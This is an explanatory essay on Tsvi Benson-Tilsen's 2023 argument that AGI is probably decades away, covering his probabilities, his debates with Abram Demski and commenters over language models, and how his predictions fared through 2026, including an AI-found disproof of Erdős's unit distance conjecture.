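# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's 2023 case that AGI is probably decades away

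## What does the post forecast, and on what view of how AGI gets made?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability, though definitions vary. A person's "timelines" are their probabilities for when AGI will arrive, and short timelines mean expecting it within about ten years. Timelines matter most to people who think AGI could cause human extinction, because the time remaining limits which precautions can be ready.

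In July 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Benson-Tilsen also posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 July, under the username TsviBT (2023). Benson-Tilsen had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe. In an earlier answer, in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, Benson-Tilsen described MIRI as strong in strategic knowledge about the danger and in research on safe AI that universities and companies would not produce by default. The forecast that AGI is probably decades away therefore comes from a member of the community most worried about AGI, who thinks that AGI built with present knowledge would kill everyone.

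The post came out during a lively debate about AGI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Both rest on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and usually receive further training to follow instructions. Some people already considered these models near-human general intelligences. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had written a report on how much computing power it would take to create transformative AI. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes the report as an important anchor for many people's views, but casts doubt on how informative its conclusions are, because its methods yield such different dates. *AGI in sight*, another LessWrong post of the period, lists reasons people gave for building AGI quickly, including the wish to build it before an authoritarian country does.

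Two years later, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi explained why he argues against this mood. He thinks people trying to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) overemphasize plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years, so he argues that AGI is not extremely likely to come that soon. This claim is much weaker than a median of 2075, and a reader can accept it while rejecting the date.

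### The definition and the conceptual AGI view

Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as an AI that affects the world on a very large scale in the way humanity does. It develops methods for figuring things out, uses them to learn a great deal more, and then uses what it has learned to build powerful artifacts that rearrange matter. A system does not qualify just because it can pass examinations, do office work or cause great harm. For example, a fairly narrow AI that searched configurations of atoms until it found a way to manufacture things with atomic precision could destroy humanity, or help to save it, without being AGI in this sense. This definition is demanding, and some apparent disagreements about when AGI will arrive are partly disagreements about what the term means.

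The forecast rests on Benson-Tilsen's "conceptual AGI" view, which holds that humanity will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. Examples include gradient descent (adjusting a network step by step to reduce its error), recombination, probability distributions, universal computation (the idea of one machine that can run any program), search, and optimizing the world towards a goal. On this view, such ideas come largely from a few original thinkers, whom Benson-Tilsen calls natural philosophers, and many of the ideas have to come in order because they depend on earlier ones.

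The conceptual AGI view doesn't imply a date by itself. Someone could hold it and expect AGI next year because they think the last necessary idea has already been published. Benson-Tilsen also claims, though "not super strongly", that humanity still lacks some of the necessary ideas.

One commenter found that hedge hard to square with the post's probabilities, which seemed to require a firm belief that current techniques are far from AGI. Benson-Tilsen answered that strong minds are the most structurally rich things there are, and that it would be odd to expect to make one by default. He compared the problem to one in biology. Craig Venter had produced a partly synthetic life form, but Benson-Tilsen asked how long it would take to build a self-sustaining, spreading organism without copying DNA from existing life. The commenter replied that AI developers can copy too, since they have training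 data. Benson-Tilsen granted the difference but doubted that the data directly reveal what a builder of minds would need to know. The comparison makes long timelines intelligible, but it doesn't provide what the commenter had asked for, a way to measure how much is missing.

### The 2023 probabilities

Benson-Tilsen gave a 3% to 10% chance of AGI within the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% chance in the 45 or so years after that. The median was about 2075, with a long tail beyond it. Benson-Tilsen raised the 3% to 10% estimate to allow for the chance that the whole model was wrong.

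At the middle of each range, the forecast gives AGI a chance of about half a percentage point a year in the first period and nearly one a year in the second. The chance rises because some ideas seemed to be missing in 2023, but finding them might take only a couple of decades. Benson-Tilsen also thought that researchers were "distracted". A commenter asked whether they would turn to the basic questions about intelligence once progress from scaling existing methods stalled. Benson-Tilsen replied that they would to some extent, which was why AGI looked more likely in 2037 than in 2027. The long tail reflects the possibility that civilization collapses or that AGI is extremely hard to make, plus a very small chance that humanity coordinates for a long time not to make it. On the other hand, LLMs looked able to earn a lot of money, which made a collapse in AI funding less likely.

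The figures are barely consistent. The cumulative probability reaches 50% almost exactly in 2075 at the upper ends of both ranges, but is only 43% in the early 2080s at the lower ends.

Benson-Tilsen gave these figures reluctantly, calling them "butt-numbers", and argued that published probabilities feed information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. They also encourage shallow alliances between people who share a number, and hide the reasoning that would be useful to others. A single probability also mixes questions the forecaster has some insight into with questions the forecaster has no insight into. For instance, the date of AGI depends on how many people will be doing original research in 15 years, a largely social question about which Benson-Tilsen had no idea.

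In a later comment, Benson-Tilsen guessed that fifteen years earlier, people concerned with existential risk would have found such timelines fairly normal, while most AI researchers would have found them shockingly short. Another participant recalled, imperfectly, that a median of 2040 was fairly typical in a large 2010 discussion around the Singularity Institute (now MIRI).

### Waiting for several insights

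Benson-Tilsen suggested that anyone who wanted a model with explicit components start from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the waiting time until the k-th event when events arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If AGI needs k more insights and they arrive this way, the wait for AGI follows this distribution. It suits the conceptual AGI view because AGI can't arrive until every missing insight has. If only one is missing, AGI could come at any moment, but if several are missing, it will come early only if they happen to arrive in quick succession.

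The following illustration uses invented numbers, which are not Benson-Tilsen's. Suppose that four insights are missing in mid-2023 and that one arrives every 14 years on average. Write x for the number of years elapsed divided by 14. The probability that all four have arrived is then

P = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6)

The four terms in the bracket cover the cases where AGI is still out of reach because only zero, one, two or three insights have arrived. P reaches one half at x = 3.67, or about 51 years, which puts the median near 2075, as in the post. But after 12.5 years, x is 0.89 and P is only about 1.3%, well below the post's 3% to 10%. The formula also gives too little probability to very distant dates.

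A mixture that spreads the probability over several values of k fixes both ends of the distribution, and it is reasonable when nobody knows how many insights are missing. Benson-Tilsen told a commenter that humanity is plausibly very close to AGI, with one more insight about how to tie things together enough to set off rapid progress. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one insight is missing, a 70% chance that four are and a 20% chance that eight are, with insights arriving at the same rate in each case.

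| Period | Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | Four insights missing | Mixture of one, four and eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12.5 years, to about 2036 | 3–10% | 1.3% | 7% |
| Next 45 years, to about 2081 | 40–45% | 57% | 45% |
| Later or never | 45–57% (the remainder) | 41% | 48% |
| Median | about 2075 | about 2075 | about 2079 |

Nearly all of the mixture's early probability comes from the 10% chance that only one insight is missing. A forecaster who raised that chance to 40% would put the probability of AGI by 2036 at roughly one in four, while still holding the conceptual AGI view. The short-term forecast therefore depends heavily on the forecaster's confidence that several insights are missing, and Benson-Tilsen said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

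The suggested model then stretches the distribution according to how many people do original AI research over time. If twice as many original thinkers found insights twice as fast, the waiting times would halve. Benson-Tilsen doubts that extra people help that much when each insight depends on the one before.

### Growing inputs and simulated evolution

Benson-Tilsen had heard many different reasons for expecting AGI soon and was unsure how to interpret the variety. Early AGI might be overdetermined, with many routes leading to it. The people giving the reasons might share a premise that Benson-Tilsen had failed to grasp, such as that AGI needs no progress in algorithms. They might also be rationalizing a belief they held on other grounds, and they were certainly a selected group. The post answers their arguments one at a time.

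Carl Shulman argued in an interview that the computing power spent on machine learning was growing about four times as fast as it had for most of the history of AI. Nobody knows how much AGI requires, but the field is moving through the possible amounts unusually quickly, so the chance of reaching the required amount in any given year is now unusually high. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning only if all the necessary inputs are growing. On the conceptual AGI view, original thinking about intelligence is a necessary input, and it was growing only somewhat. Many of the new researchers were scaling up, applying or varying existing ideas, and their work was correlated, so ten of them made fewer than ten independent attempts.

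This answer will not persuade anyone who doubts the conceptual AGI view, and Benson-Tilsen does not support it with a count of original thinkers. Computing power may also help people find ideas. One commenter had several projects on hold until LLMs get between a hundred and a million times faster, and so found timelines of 20 or 50 years hard to believe. Benson-Tilsen agreed that more computing power would let people try new things, some of which would raise capabilities a good deal, but expected the gains to level off.

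Shulman's next argument, which also appears in Cotra's report, is that enough computing power would eventually let researchers find AGI by running a very large simulated evolution, if they had not already made it by other means. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but doesn't think this brings AGI close. Setting up such an evolution would take significant new ideas and a huge engineering effort. The most likely result of an attempt is that nothing interesting happens, because life never gets started or the simulated creatures never get far beyond the abilities their designers built in. Researchers could simulate the physics in finer detail, or search many possible worlds for a fruitful one, but both multiply the computation needed. Shortcuts could reduce the computation, but may also rule out the paths by which evolution found what mattered. Evolution also takes a long run of successive generations,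 and shortening that run would itself be a conceptual advance.

Benson-Tilsen remarked in passing that AGI must be feasible because evolution produced general intelligence, and one commenter instead took this as a reason to expect AGI soon. The commenter argued that evolution is an extremely dumb process, working under biological constraints that human designers do not face, yet it produced a general intelligence that runs on about 10 watts. A problem that such a process could solve can contain only so many hard, independent obstacles, and LLMs suggest that people can overcome at least some of them far faster than evolution did. *10 quick takes about AGI* also treats evolution as an upper limit on the difficulty, and adds that ordinary training on text prediction has already produced weak versions of the algorithms behind abstract reasoning.

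Benson-Tilsen agreed that evolution is inefficient and that people will need far less time and fewer resources, but he disputed the commenter's description of evolution as brute force. He argued that it draws on many design ideas, held in genomes and in the structure of ecosystems, and searches along many dimensions at once. He added that recent progress might continue for a long time within a limited range of abilities and never reach the rest. The commenter was reluctant to set any such limit on human ingenuity, and pointed out that evolution did no philosophy, so explicit theorizing cannot be the only way to fill in the missing pieces. Someone else objected that the same reasoning would have worked fifty years earlier, when computers had just overcome what seemed a major obstacle by proving mathematical theorems.

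The commenter makes a good case that the difficulty is finite but a weaker one about the date, because a median of 2075 is well within the commenter's own estimate that people would probably succeed "in decades or centuries at the most".

### Blockers, missing pieces and the bitter lesson

Benson-Tilsen also disputes the common argument that AGI could arrive at any time because researchers have removed the known blockers that earlier systems faced. People can make this argument without claiming to have a design, since modern machine learning often produces systems that perform a task although nobody understands how. Benson-Tilsen concedes that point but replies that intelligence needs a positive cause. A bridge does not carry weight merely because nothing prevents it from doing so, and most computer programs do not keep gaining new abilities in an open-ended way.

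Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with much shorter timelines, countered that things that grow tend to succeed unless something blocks them, and that breeders have improved animals for millennia while understanding almost nothing about how animals work inside. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders select from genomes that evolution has already optimized, whereas AI researchers have no comparable stock of mental material. Benson-Tilsen would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were recombining and mutating emulations of whole human brains. Likewise, an engineer adapting a familiar design can assume it will work because earlier designs supply the details missing from the sketch, but nobody has built an AGI to borrow from.

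Another version of the argument, based on competition, is that so many people are trying to make AGI that someone will succeed unless a strong obstacle stops everyone. Benson-Tilsen finds this roughly true as a prediction about effort. Using it as evidence that the necessary understanding already exists is a mistake, because that counts discoveries those people have yet to make as already made.

The best objection to this group of answers came from a commenter, who argued that when a simple and revealing experiment can be assembled from available parts, experts can find it by intuition, without a clear theory. Blind search becomes less promising if no new parts have appeared for a while and people have tried many combinations. But AI in 2023 had many new parts, some of them found by blind experimentation, and scaling might yet supply more. One could therefore expect several years of unusually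 many advances without being able to name any of them, and since current systems were already impressive, even modest advances might be enough for AGI.

Benson-Tilsen replied that the current wave was special but "a very far cry from being clearly on the ramp up to AGI". The commenter did not claim that it clearly was, and thought that the wave might run out before AGI, that no theory could predict whether it would, and that the next few years would shift the estimate considerably either way. Benson-Tilsen was then unsure that they disagreed, having already given AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years. But the objection does weaken the analogy with bridges. If people can find important parts by trying things, the rate of discovery depends partly on how many experiments they can run, which grows with computing power, unlike the supply of original thinkers.

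Others hold that AGI needs just one more ingredient. Benson-Tilsen had heard memory, self-play, continual learning, sparsity and AI that does AI research proposed, among others. The argument for self-play is that today's algorithms can learn anything given enough data, that data are running short, and that a system playing against itself generates unlimited data. Besides the point about bridges, Benson-Tilsen objects that the same name covers both weak and powerful versions of an idea. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against copies of itself, is a real success of self-play. Evolution and children also use a form of self-play, but theirs has a much richer structure, and the success of the simple kind is little evidence that the richer kind is near. The warning is fair, though it doesn't establish that any particular ingredient will fall short.

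The last of the five arguments starts from "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built around researchers' own knowledge of a task. Some people conclude that computing power matters in AI and clever algorithms do not. Benson-Tilsen disagrees, because somebody still has to invent the general methods. Sutton's comparison favours one kind of idea, about how to direct computation at a problem, over another kind, about the problem itself.

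This seems like the right reading of Sutton, but it doesn't settle when AGI will arrive. One commenter thought the post's points were mostly correct but still expected AGI soon. The commenter believed that neuroscience and machine learning were close to discovering a new general method more like the brain's, and that LLMs would speed up the search by helping with code and the scientific literature.

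## Why does the post treat language models as weak evidence, and what do critics reply?

Some people expected AGI soon because they thought LLMs could already do most of what humans can and were still improving. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen agrees that LLMs are scary and should shorten timelines somewhat. But he thinks they are weaker evidence that AGI is near than they seem, because of how they acquire their abilities.

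Benson-Tilsen argues that an LLM can combine the concepts it acquires in training in new ways and draw new deductions from them, within some range. But these concepts are partial, and they don't grow or change to fit a new setting as a person's would, so there will be analogies that people can use and a trained LLM can't. He also thinks that an LLM's concepts are mostly "in the data", though he admits this is vague. He has noticed that people who regard LLMs as nearly AGI often excuse a failure by saying that the relevant thing wasn't in the data.

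More training gives an LLM more partial concepts, but it needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing. Training it continually by the same method wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't quickly form new concepts or rework old ones. Benson-Tilsen concludes that people have far more powerful "generators" of understanding than LLMs, and that LLMs are weak evidence that anyone knows how to build something that keeps improving without limit.

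Benson-Tilsen thinks that the same algorithms let people learn from little data and come up with new ideas, so if a system needs vast amounts of data, there is little evidence that it has those algorithms. He doesn't mainly mean that AI would need too much data to do research. He grants that the amount of data a system needs is an imperfect sign. If an LLM matched GPT-4 after reading less than ten times as much as a well-read adult, he would be confused and somewhat more scared, but wouldn't necessarily conclude that AGI was close.

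Nick Tarleton accepted most of these observations in a comment on the post, but suggested that a clever method of continual training might need few new ideas, and that developers could perhaps make up for its inefficiency with brute force. Benson-Tilsen replied that, at any given time, brute force only slightly extends the range of tasks AI can do, though neither had an experiment to settle the matter. He expected AI to advance gradually from short, familiar tasks with clear feedback to long, unusual ones, and to eliminate millions of jobs within ten years.

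### The broken inference and the missing update

A person who talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can probably also recognize the same structures in an unfamiliar setting and sense what would still be true if a property were added or removed. Benson-Tilsen argues that inferring understanding from sentences in this way doesn't work for LLMs. Developers optimize LLMs for short tasks that are easy to score and have many examples. The best signs of understanding take a long time to appear, are hard to score and leave few examples to learn from.

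Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, described running into this failure in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen about whether AGI was likely by 2030. Demski reported that LLMs gave flawless explanations of textbook category theory but made basic mistakes when a question departed from the textbook. Their proofs of new theorems usually assumed what they were supposed to prove. He suspected that the models had been trained to satisfy every request, even when the right response was "I don't know." He hadn't tried the category theory questions on models trained to reason in steps, and LLM-based systems have since solved open mathematical problems, so his examples describe an earlier generation of models.

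The broken inference leads to what Benson-Tilsen calls a missing update. People saw impressive behaviour from LLMs and rightly concluded that someone had invented a surprisingly general intelligence. They should also have concluded that such behaviour requires less general intelligence than they had thought.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two conclusions compete. Suppose that someone in 2020 is 95% sure that only a general intelligence could write fluent essays, and thinks there is a 5% chance that a company will build one by 2023. If the first belief is wrong, imitating enough text is sufficient to write fluent essays. Once a program writes them, the chance that the company has built a general intelligence rises from 5% to 51%, but so does the chance that fluent essays never required one. Someone who never questions the first belief would instead become certain that general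 intelligence has arrived.

The example treats general intelligence as all or nothing, which it probably isn't. Tarleton also pointed out that the missing update weakens the evidence from LLMs without cancelling it. Demski found that such fluent conversation came with less real understanding than he had expected, which fits Benson-Tilsen's view. But simply making models larger had achieved more than he expected, and he now doubted that AI needed deep, once-in-a-century insights.

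### The child, the chair and the five steps

In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen described more precisely what LLMs lack. A person gains an idea "originarily" when it arises in their own thinking, and non-originarily when, for example, they copy it. An originary idea need not be new to the world, since people can reinvent things. He argued that children learn to think of chairs largely by themselves, rather than by copying the concept, and then connect the concept with the word. LLMs don't gain ideas originarily, and whether AGI is near depends on whether AI can.

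Demski agreed that LLMs mostly learn about chairs by copying people, but he thought the models were slightly creative and would become more so. He also worried that sceptics would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't yet do. Benson-Tilsen conceded that a trained LLM has a "tiny but nonzero" amount of flexible intelligence, so the two disagreed about how much it has and what that would lead to.

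Benson-Tilsen then restated his whole case in five steps, one of them with a corollary:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Before looking at the evidence, we should not expect a given piece of silicon to embody those ideas, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
   - 2.1. So general intelligence is probably a long way off. People can find the ideas, but they can't do much in a couple of years.
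3. There is no strong evidence that we already have all or most of the ideas.
4. So we should be fairly uninformed about when it will arrive, leaning somewhat towards shorter timelines.
5. An uninformed view implies "smeared out", or long, timelines.

Demski accepted the first two steps but thought 2.1 didn't follow, because the same argument would seem to show that bridges are always a long way off. A commenter defended the step by saying that bridges *were* a long way off at most times when none existed. Demski answered that simple bridges are easy to build, and that such a pessimistic starting point would also have ruled out most of what exists in the modern world.

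Demski is right about the logic. Steps 1 and 2 make it unlikely that general intelligence will appear by accident, but leave open how long people will take to find the ideas if they are looking for them. Step 2.1 simply adds that people can't do much in a couple of years, which is the point in dispute.

Step 5 has a similar gap. Someone with no idea when AGI will arrive might spread their probability evenly over the next 100 years, which gives a 5% chance of AGI in the first five. But they might instead treat a wait of one to two years as being as likely as a wait of 10 to 20 or 40 to 80. Over a range of one to 100 years, that gives a 35% chance of AGI within five years. So ignorance alone doesn't make timelines long, though it does mean that a forecaster needs good evidence to go as high as 60%, where Demski began.

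### How far training can go beyond human data

Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if AI progress stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because LLMs learn mainly from human data. Demski conceded this but argued that newer training methods had twice raised the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people produce many examples of. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit towards what people can recognize as good. Training on problems with checkable answers followed in 2024. The model tries each problem with a long chain of reasoning, and developers train it further on the chains that succeed. The limit then becomes what people can test, which may lie far above what they can do.

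Benson-Tilsen answered that tests favour short, standardized tasks with clear feedback. Evolution acts on whole lives, so it can select a genetic change whose benefits take 20 years to appear. He therefore expected AI research to make mostly the easier advances. Demski agreed that evolution differs in this way but disagreed about the consequences. He expected that a model would eventually have to invent new abstractions in its reasoning to get better at proving theorems.

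He also described two higher ceilings. The "deductive closure" of human knowledge is everything that follows from some combination of what people know. The "inductive closure" adds whatever one can infer from patterns in that knowledge, then whatever follows from the additions, and so on. A commenter objected that the deductive closure would include every provable theorem, which even a superintelligence might not reach, and Demski agreed that he should have limited the computation allowed. Even a small part of the deductive closure would take AI well past any single expert.

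Benson-Tilsen doubted that this knowledge includes how to think. Mathematicians publish tidy proofs and leave out the failed ideas, false starts and small corrections that led to them, so a model's training text contains the results of discovery but not the process. This is a good argument about models that imitate published text, but it is weaker for models trained on problems with checkable answers, because those models produce their own false starts and developers reward the reasoning that recovers from them.

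### Inferring a fact that no example states

For induction, Demski relied on *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further training on many small examples that together implied a fact but never stated it. In one task, the examples gave distances and directions between known cities and a place labelled, for example, "City 50337". The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. They then asked the model about the place without showing it any examples or letting it reason in steps. GPT-3.5 named the right city, such as Paris, 56% of the time.

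Other tasks asked the models to infer a coin's bias from single flips, or the values of hidden variables from sums. After training on the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, GPT-3.5 could write correct definitions for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. The hardest task mixed two functions without naming either. GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than a baseline would, but did poorly. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both models. The researchers called the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to matter yet in realistic settings.

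Benson-Tilsen replied that the models were attaching a label to something they already had, which "is not the important part". That seems right for the cities, since GPT-3.5 already had information about Paris. It was also given about 5,000 examples per city, whereas three accurate distances are enough to locate a point on a globe, though the researchers weren't trying to minimize the number of examples. The mixed functions are better evidence for Demski, because the model had no indication that there were two functions to find, but the functions were familiar ones, such as 3x and x − 1. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later work in which LLMs could infer what behaviour their training was teaching them, but this too was something they could already describe.

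### Learning from as many words as a child

Demski thought LLMs needed so much data mainly because companies had put little effort into using less. He had changed his mind after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child might realistically encounter. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the challenge's engineering aim as encouraging training methods that need less data. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the two standard tracks. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants can go through the data ten times and use unlimited computing power.

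According to Demski, such models had reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He argued that this should have been impossible if the LLM design couldn't represent human concepts, and that a well-funded attempt might reach GPT-4's level or higher. Benson-Tilsen asked what the point was, given that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. When a commenter repeated the argument, Benson-Tilsen objected to revising beliefs based on the results of an attempt nobody had made.

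BabyLM shows that a model can learn a lot of language from much less text. But the 2026 tests, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), mainly cover grammar, basic comprehension and similarity to how people read and how children acquire words. A model could do well on them without forming any concept originarily. The first training collections also weren't especially childlike. Only 39% of their text was developmentally plausible, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

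### Does automating research take creativity?

Demski's other main argument was that AI could speed up AI research dramatically with little creativity of its own. He thought the field had always had more ideas than it could implement. A professor's design for a mind might take graduate students 30 years to implement, and AI might cut this to a few weeks. Even an LLM with no ideas could search the existing research and combine the best of it in one system, with people supplying the ingenuity.

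Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up progress towards AGI, but thought it was unlikely to do much more than double the pace, because the necessary ideas come rarely and the AI companies weren't working on them.

In a comment on the post, he compared research to a program that spends 50% of its time on one part and 25% on each of two others. Cutting the first part to 1% makes the program almost twice as fast, but going further to 0.1% makes almost no difference. But the limit depends on how much of the work AI can take over. If it could take over 90%, research could go up to ten times as fast. Demski also asked why AGI should depend on the rarest kind of discovery. Programmers often make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster through several modest improvements, and AI researchers can quickly find out whether something works.

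### Are new concepts just combinations of old ones?

Raemon, another commenter on the post, doubted that new concepts are what matters. Raemon argued that intelligence is mostly combining concepts, which very smart people do faster, with better building blocks and a more efficient search for useful ones. Raemon thought current models had nearly all the tools of a moderately smart person. They mainly needed to get better at noticing when their thinking had gone wrong and at pursuing long plans, which a lot of varied training might achieve.

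Benson-Tilsen answered that differences between people reveal little about the tools intelligence requires, because nearly all children have nearly all of them and use them to construct their world. He saw no reason to believe current models had those tools, and otherwise referred Raemon to the post. His reply doesn't really answer the point about search. A system that searched efficiently enough through combinations of old concepts might produce what Benson-Tilsen would count as new ones. But efficient search might be one of the ideas researchers are missing, as Raemon recognized.

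Benson-Tilsen had suggested an experiment that might help, in which researchers would train an LLM on text that covers momentum and rotation but never angular momentum, then give it examples and time to think. He would be impressed if it could then answer questions about angular momentum, which is new in a way that "red and smaller than a microwave" isn't. Tarleton expected reasoning models to do this soon. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wouldn't be very surprised, and that his example was confused because people had studied angular momentum in detail before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, the operation that now defines it. It was therefore unclear what else the researchers should remove from the training text.

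*Connecting the Dots* includes a simpler test of learning within a conversation, in which the researchers put up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them. It did worse on every task than it did after training, and essentially failed on the cities, coins and hidden variables. But the researchers didn't let it reason in steps, so the result is weak evidence about the reasoning models that came later. In 2025 Demski was unsure whether LLMs could create new concepts from context to a limited extent or hardly at all. He expected larger models to improve this ability only a little, and deliberate innovation to improve it much more.

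### From 60% to 30%

Early in the dialogue, Demski put the probability of superintelligence by 2030 at about 60%. Benson-Tilsen gave the companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by then, and later put his overall probability at around 0.5% or 1%. To move from 4% to 60%, someone would need evidence that is 36 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. Benson-Tilsen couldn't find evidence that strong in Demski's arguments. He said he would have disagreed with 15% too, but wouldn't have found it so strange.

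Demski's probability for each year falls sharply after 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year, or 160 over four years. He thought this growth would need too much money, electricity and construction to continue beyond 2030 without something extreme happening, and that it might falter after 2028. Progress would then slow. If superintelligence hadn't been reached by then, that would also be evidence that the current approach doesn't work.

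Benson-Tilsen asked why the probability should fall off so steeply, when researchers might need an improvement of any size. Demski replied that the steepness came mainly from the money running out. But he also said he wouldn't go above 10% if larger training runs were the only change by July 2030. Most of his 60% therefore depended on new methods, and slower growth in computing power would affect those only to the extent that researchers need ever larger experiments to find them.

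By the end, Demski had moved somewhat towards Benson-Tilsen's view and lowered his estimate to about 30%. He reasoned that AI companies had made a major change to their training methods about once every two years, which left time for only one or two more before AI itself had to speed up the research. Either those changes would have to be enough, or scaling would have to succeed before the money ran out.

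## How have its predictions fared by the end of 2026?

AGI has not arrived, but that is almost no evidence for Benson-Tilsen's forecast, since someone who expected AGI in 2030 would not have expected it by now either. His shorter-term predictions are a better test. Commenters repeatedly pressed him to name things LLMs would not do soon, and he reluctantly named several.

### What LLMs were not supposed to do

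In the summer of 2023, a commenter on the post asked what an LLM could do within three years that would make Benson-Tilsen expect AGI substantially sooner. He answered that it would have to understand things deeply enough to find new analogies and reshape its ideas when it learned something new. The commenter suggested solving a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people found useful. Benson-Tilsen thought this was too easy, because a short program could print a long list of definitions by combining standard properties, and a few would probably be new and useful. An LLM would have impressed him by inventing a standard mathematical definition of curvature before any person had.

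Someone else took the post to imply a bolder prediction, that within three years no LLM would produce a new concept that caught on in any field, for instance by being accepted by more than 10% of the people in it or appearing in a widely cited paper. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, apart from "lame edge cases" where an LLM had helped a little. He said he would become much more worried if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's and about as often as a human scientist does.

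Around the turn of 2025, another commenter told him that people with short timelines needed predictions they could judge. He replied in the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, listing the last three items below.

| What AI would not do soon | When he said it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a new concept that a field widely adopts | Summer 2023, for three years | Probably held, though one case is arguable |
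| Answer questions about angular momentum after training without it | Summer 2023 | Benson-Tilsen withdrew it in 2025 |
| Come up alone with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of mathematicians | About the turn of 2025 | Held so far |
| Do insightful science alone | About the turn of 2025 | Doubtful if mathematics counts as science |
| Match the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data | About the turn of 2025 | Held so far |

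He withdrew the angular momentum experiment because he had come to think that most concepts are spread over a long period of intellectual history and so are hard to remove from a training text.

Benson-Tilsen later softened the prediction about mathematical concepts, saying it was plausible that AI would show some "impoverished" ability to form concepts, because parts of the process might allow fast feedback. He would still be surprised by large numbers of AI concepts as interesting and useful as human ones. Someone who graded the list gave this item a "weak no", meaning that AI had probably produced a couple of such concepts but not many, and Benson-Tilsen asked for the best example.

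A commenter proposed a much more precise test. Starting from only the axioms of set theory, an AI would have to solve more than 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without ever having seen human proofs, problems or libraries of formal mathematics. Benson-Tilsen said this would be "really crazy to see" and would probably mean that the AI could also invent interesting concepts. He was much less sure what to conclude from a score of 25%. The test is harder than his own, as he pointed out, but people could agree on whether a system had passed. The famous results of 2026 don't show whether an AI could pass it, because the models behind them had learned from human mathematics.

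### The unit distance problem

The best-documented of those results concerns a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly 1 apart? A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives slightly more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

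In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had tried on a collection of Erdős's problems. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Alon, Bloom, Sawin and six other mathematicians explained the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In their account, the argument starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Some fractions made from these numbers, such as (3 + 4i)/5, have length 1, so adding such a fraction to a point gives another point at distance 1. An arrangement can therefore have many unit distances if it comes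 from a number system with many elements of length 1.

The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with a series of ever larger number systems. The resulting arrangement has at most A^f points and at least ½ × B^f unit distances, where f measures the size of the number system and A and B stay the same as f grows. An arrangement of n points therefore has at least ½ × n^(log B / log A) unit distances. If B is larger than A, the exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, which disproves the conjecture however small that amount is. In the simplified version that the mathematicians worked out in full, it is about 6 × 10^(−38).

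Most of the ingredients were old. Golod and Shafarevich had shown decades earlier that suitable infinite series of number fields, the number systems used here, exist, and other mathematicians had used such series to build codes and pack spheres. The method for producing many elements of length 1 resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had published for a different purpose. Even the idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields was "not altogether new". The new parts were letting the size of the number field grow without limit in this problem, and the two lemmas that make this work. Alon and colleagues quote the passage of the model's reasoning that raises enormous size as a possible source of counterexamples and concludes that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

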